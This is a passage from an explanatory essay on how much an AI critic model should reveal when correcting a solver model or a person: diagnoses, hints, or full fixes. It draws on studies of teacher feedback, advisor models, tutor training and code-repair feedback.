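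Whether a critic should give the fix depends partly on whether the student can apply the correction elsewhere. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) cites earlier research in which teachers gave direct feedback 65.3% of the time for errors that no general rule covers. For errors covered by a rule, they gave direct feedback 36.7% of the time and indirect feedback 58.7% of the time.

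These figures describe what teachers do, which isn't necessarily what works best, but the pattern makes sense. A learner can't work out from a general rule that English speakers say "depend on" and not "depend of", so the teacher might as well give the right preposition. But a learner who works out a rule about verb tenses can use it again. The colour of the man's clothes is like the preposition, while correcting the double count is like working out the tense rule, because the same reasoning applies whenever two sets overlap.

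For critics, the acceptable level of disclosure depends on what the feedback is for.

| Purpose | Acceptable disclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A correct output now | Any level, if the critic is likely to be right | Only the result matters |
| A solver that improves through training | Diagnosis, hints and a worked fix, but not the final output alone | The solver needs reasoning it can use on other problems |
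| Help on problems the critic can't solve | Verdict, location, diagnosis, and corrections it can check | A complete solution from this critic would usually be wrong |
| Feedback a person can check | Location, diagnosis and a small fix | The person must judge the feedback before using it |

### A correct output now

If the critic can supply the correct answer, the system could submit that answer and may not need a reviser. Where developers can train the solver, doing so may also work better than training a critic. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written resources. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 by itself, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor and 42.4 after direct training.

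A separate critic still makes sense when developers can't change the solver, or when the critic has useful information but can't do the whole task. For example, an advisor may have learned how long a review should be, even if it writes no better than the solver. But advisors gave no significant benefit on MATH-500, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to the solver already having the knowledge an advisor could learn.

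Even for this purpose, a critic that is unsure of its fix should explain it, so that the reviser has a chance to notice a mistake instead of copying it.

### A solver that improves through training

Evidence from training models gives little support for withholding the fix altogether. In the CriticOPD experiment, adding the answer to a critique slightly improved the student's later accuracy, although training with the answer alone made it worse. The captioning model also learned most from critiques that contained fixes. One could therefore object to applying the assistance dilemma to models, since there seems to be no reason to hold anything back if more disclosure produces better training data.

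The objection is strong when training changes the solver's weights. The algorithm can train the solver on a corrected solution whether the solver found the correction or copied it from the critic. The value of that training depends on whether the text contains reasoning the solver can use on a new problem. A full worked solution might, but a bare answer such as "12" doesn't. Even a full solution may be of little use if the solver could never have produced it without the critic, which is why Xia and colleagues reward hints that lead to solutions the solver could plausibly have written without them.

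A critic has more reason to withhold the fix when the goal is for the solver to become independent over a series of problems. Macina and colleagues found that training reduced their tutor's use of *support fading* (gradually withdrawing help, for example by assigning independent work). The benefits of fading come later, but the reward covered only one conversation and the test after it. A critic rewarded for one revision at a time would also not be rewarded for helping the solver need it less.

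### Problems the critic can't solve

Handing over solutions is most harmful when people need a critic to help with work beyond its own ability. A critic that can solve 5% of the problems would be wrong about 19 times out of 20 if it always gave an answer. Training can also leave a critic weak at this work even when every fix it rewards is correct, because a critic rewarded for solving easy problems for the reviser gets little practice at finding errors in solutions it couldn't have written. Developers who want a critic for such work therefore have a good reason to restrict handover in training, even on problems where giving the answer would help.

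A critic that can't solve a problem may be unable to diagnose the error either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first mistake in a student's solution even when they could see the reference solution. They did much better with a corrected version of the student's solution. This version kept the student's approach, so its steps were easier to compare with the original.

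Writing a fix can help a critic diagnose an error, and the critic could draft one privately without sending it to the reviser. But the critic can't rely on this method when it can't solve the problem. Forbidding fixes would stop the critic from passing on wrong solutions, but wouldn't make it better at finding errors.

The restriction shouldn't cover every correction either. The experts in the captioning study found it hard to write captions of 200 to 400 words from scratch, but they could still correct individual details. Similarly, a critic that can't complete a long proof may notice that the proof gives 7 × 8 as 54, and it has no reason to withhold the correct answer, 56. The critic must be able to check its correction, but that doesn't always require solving the whole problem.

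### Feedback a person can check

A person who receives only a rewritten program must work out what changed and whether the change fixes the original fault. *DPO-F+* (2025), which trains models to write feedback on code repairs for developers, identifies missing explanations as a recurring weakness. In some cases where its model's feedback was worse than a comparison model's, the feedback stated the change without explaining why the original code failed or why the repair worked. The paper suggests a brief diagnosis followed by a minimal fix.

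For the substring program, the feedback might read, "The last line adds two counts that overlap, so '10' counts twice. Subtract the substrings that meet both conditions." A programmer can check the first sentence by hand before deciding whether to accept the second. More detail isn't always better. In about 19% of the cases where DPO-F+ did worse, its feedback was much longer but no more useful.

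Tests are often better evidence than the critic's explanation, since a convincing explanation can accompany a bad repair, and CTRL's critic gave a partly false diagnosis alongside a method that worked. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and many tasks have none, so the explanation is still worth reading. It also helps the reader decide how far to trust the critic. A programmer who notices that both original counts were correct has good reason to check that critic's next suggestion more carefully.

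Asking people which feedback they like is a poor substitute for this kind of checking. Furuhashi and colleagues found that learners may favour feedback that feels supportive and actionable even when it leads to fewer correct revisions. Training a critic on such preferences could reward confident instructions over explanations that help people find mistakes.
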